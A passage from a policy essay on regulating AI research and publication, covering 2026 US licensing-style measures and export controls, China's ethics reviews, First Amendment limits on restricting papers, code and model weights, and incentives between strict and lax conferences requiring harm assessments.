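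The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post in which the White House warned that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to do this, and that the models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5.

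On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that officials had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

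Going further has little legal basis. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit would need either an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block a permit without either. Officials may have turned to export control because it is an existing power.

| Measure | Status | Research projects | Papers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's general ethics rules | In force since December 2023 | Reviewed before they start | Indirectly | During development |
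| China's AI ethics measures | In force since April 2026, as a trial | Reviewed before they start | Indirectly | During development |
| US executive order | In force since June 2026; participation is voluntary | No | No | Before release, if highly capable at cyberattacks |
| US export controls | Used against two models in June 2026 | Not in this case | Not in this case, though officials used such controls against conference papers in 1982 | Yes |

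None of the American measures would have affected the voice-cloning team, because its model can't break into computers and nobody has to show the government a paper about it.

### Free speech

Extending American controls from models to papers would be difficult because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat a law that classified AI research as secret, much as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear research. Mark and Scher work for AI safety organisations and think that classification would be sound policy, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

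A government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret study of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden. To win, the government would have had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Courts have rarely found such a danger. One did in the case of the article on bomb design in *The Progressive*, but no higher court reviewed that decision.

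Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even an existential one. They also wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The security incidents of 2026 give the government a better case, but they are evidence of what models do when someone runs them. The government would still have to show that a particular paper would cause irreparable damage. The voice-cloning paper would fall far short of that standard, because fraud builds up over months, through the choices of many strangers, and banks can reduce it.

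Code is harder to classify because it both expresses ideas and does things. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to publish a paper and the source code, the version that programmers read and write. The arms export rules required a licence. He argued that this stopped him from teaching his work or presenting it at conferences, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that the code was speech. In 1999 an appeals court distinguished source code from object code, the translated form that a machine runs. In a similar case, Junger v. Daley, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. The Supreme Court has never settled how the First Amendment applies to code.

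Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. A university paper is protected speech, and a company's research probably has some protection too, though perhaps less. Training code is probably protected as well, because engineers read and discuss it. Model weights look more like object code, since nobody exchanges ideas by reading billions of numbers. If Mark and Scher are right, the government has the most freedom to restrict weights, which are also the part that researchers in 2019 were least insistent on sharing and that makes misuse easiest.

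Even a licence for models might count as a restraint on speech. It would then need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. If the American framework became compulsory, it would be hard to reconcile with the need for clear standards. Officials finalised it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not published it.

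Courts are more lenient when a rule serves national security without banning a publication outright. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, although the government had not shown that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could support limits on releasing a model that would help people make biological weapons.

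The First Amendment restrains governments, including state universities, but not private conferences, companies or foundations. NeurIPS can therefore refuse a paper that Congress could not ban. A milder law might require authors to write an assessment but let them publish their paper regardless of its findings, although forcing people to write something also raises free-speech questions.

### Academic freedom and fairness

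Private rules can still threaten academic freedom. A committee that can stop research because it is harmful may come to treat embarrassing or politically awkward findings as harmful too. This is a reason to ask about specific misuses, such as impersonation, and to require written reasons and an appeal. China's rules provide for reasons and appeals, but their idea of harm is very broad. The introduction to CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says the committees must also confirm that a technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

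A few countries and companies would probably write the rules that everyone else had to follow. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, it excluded people because they were foreign, regardless of how they intended to use the model. Crootof warns that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones. Tiered access could have the same effect if the people who vet applicants recognise only famous universities.

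Some of this is avoidable. One former program chair told Hantke and colleagues that ethics committees at security conferences needed members from more backgrounds and regions. Some interviewees said that common ethical frameworks might not suit a field with so many cultures. A conference that required approval from a university committee would shut out authors without one. To include them, it would need something like China's service centres, which can review work for people with no institution.

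### When a strict venue competes with a lax one

Suppose two conferences each accept a quarter of their submissions, and only one requires a harm assessment. An author who submits to the stricter conference must do the assessment whether or not the paper is accepted, but benefits from the conference's extra prestige only if it is. With a one-in-four chance of acceptance, that conference is the better choice only if its extra prestige is worth more than four times the burden of the assessment.

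The strict conference would mainly lose the risky papers that the assessment is meant to catch. For those papers, *c* includes writing two pages, waiting two weeks and possibly having to withhold the weights. For a harmless paper, *c* is a few minutes of answering questions, which hardly anyone would submit elsewhere to avoid.

The largest AI conferences could easily require an assessment, even if they lost submissions as a result. NeurIPS is already short of reviewers, so losing a few hundred papers would not hurt it. The loss could do more harm to a small conference that needs submissions. But the risky papers would still appear at a venue that didn't require an assessment.

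Similar arguments come up between countries. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. RANE thus treats China as the less strict country, although China requires ethics reviews and the American framework is officially voluntary. How strictly China enforces its reviews will matter more than the written rules.

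Conferences could remedy this by adopting the same rules, but the four leading security conferences still have different systems, even though they share many authors and reviewers. Three have ethics committees, while the fourth, CCS, relies on the chairs of its subject tracks. Only USENIX Security has required an ethics section, for its 2025 and 2026 conferences, and in July 2026 it announced that the section would be optional for 2027.

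Hantke and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to rate the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences. The average was 4.00 out of 5, and adding outside ethics experts to the committees scored 4.60. But the interviewees had been told to ignore practical limits, and even supporters saw many. The conferences have tight timetables and separate organisers, and it was unclear who would pay for a joint committee or be responsible for its mistakes. Some preferred a joint body that would write the principles and let each conference decide its own cases. That would stop authors from choosing a conference for its weaker rules, though they could still hope for more lenient reviewers. One junior researcher thought that less prestigious conferences would eventually copy the leading ones.

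Nishi and colleagues propose carrying ethics flags over to the next venue, which would help with papers that a conference has already questioned. The new ethics reviewer would see what kind of concern the earlier one had raised, but the technical reviewers would not, so an old flag should not bias their scores. The workload looks manageable. Over about five years, 1,857 flagged papers were rejected from ICLR or withdrawn. If all of them were resubmitted and each took an ethics reviewer two hours, the total would be about 3,700 hours, spread over several conferences.

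A bigger difficulty is that a later conference often couldn't tell whether an author had hidden a flag, because NeurIPS and ICML, unlike ICLR, publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. To check, the conferences would have to share confidential records. Carrying flags over also does nothing about a risky paper submitted straight to a lax venue.

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to require a short ethics submission early in a project, before authors may submit the full paper. Few people might use a voluntary version. Two senior researchers in the security study said authors could once ask for advice about a paper's ethics, but the service closed partly because so few used it. Requiring the submission would be awkward if each conference ran its own process, because authors often don't know at the start of a project where they will submit.

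Doing one assessment that everyone can use would be simpler. China's AI measures already allow institutions that work together to recognise one another's reviews. Similarly, a funder or university could require the assessment when a project begins, and conferences and preprint servers could ask for a record of it, with an update if the results had changed the risks. An author who already had the record would need to do almost no extra work to submit to a strict conference, so *c* would be close to zero and the author would have little reason to go elsewhere.

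Authors with no grant and no employer requirement would still face the full cost at the strict conference, but they could skip conferences altogether. The voice-cloning model in the example takes $30,000 of computing, so a small company could build it and put it online without anyone's approval.
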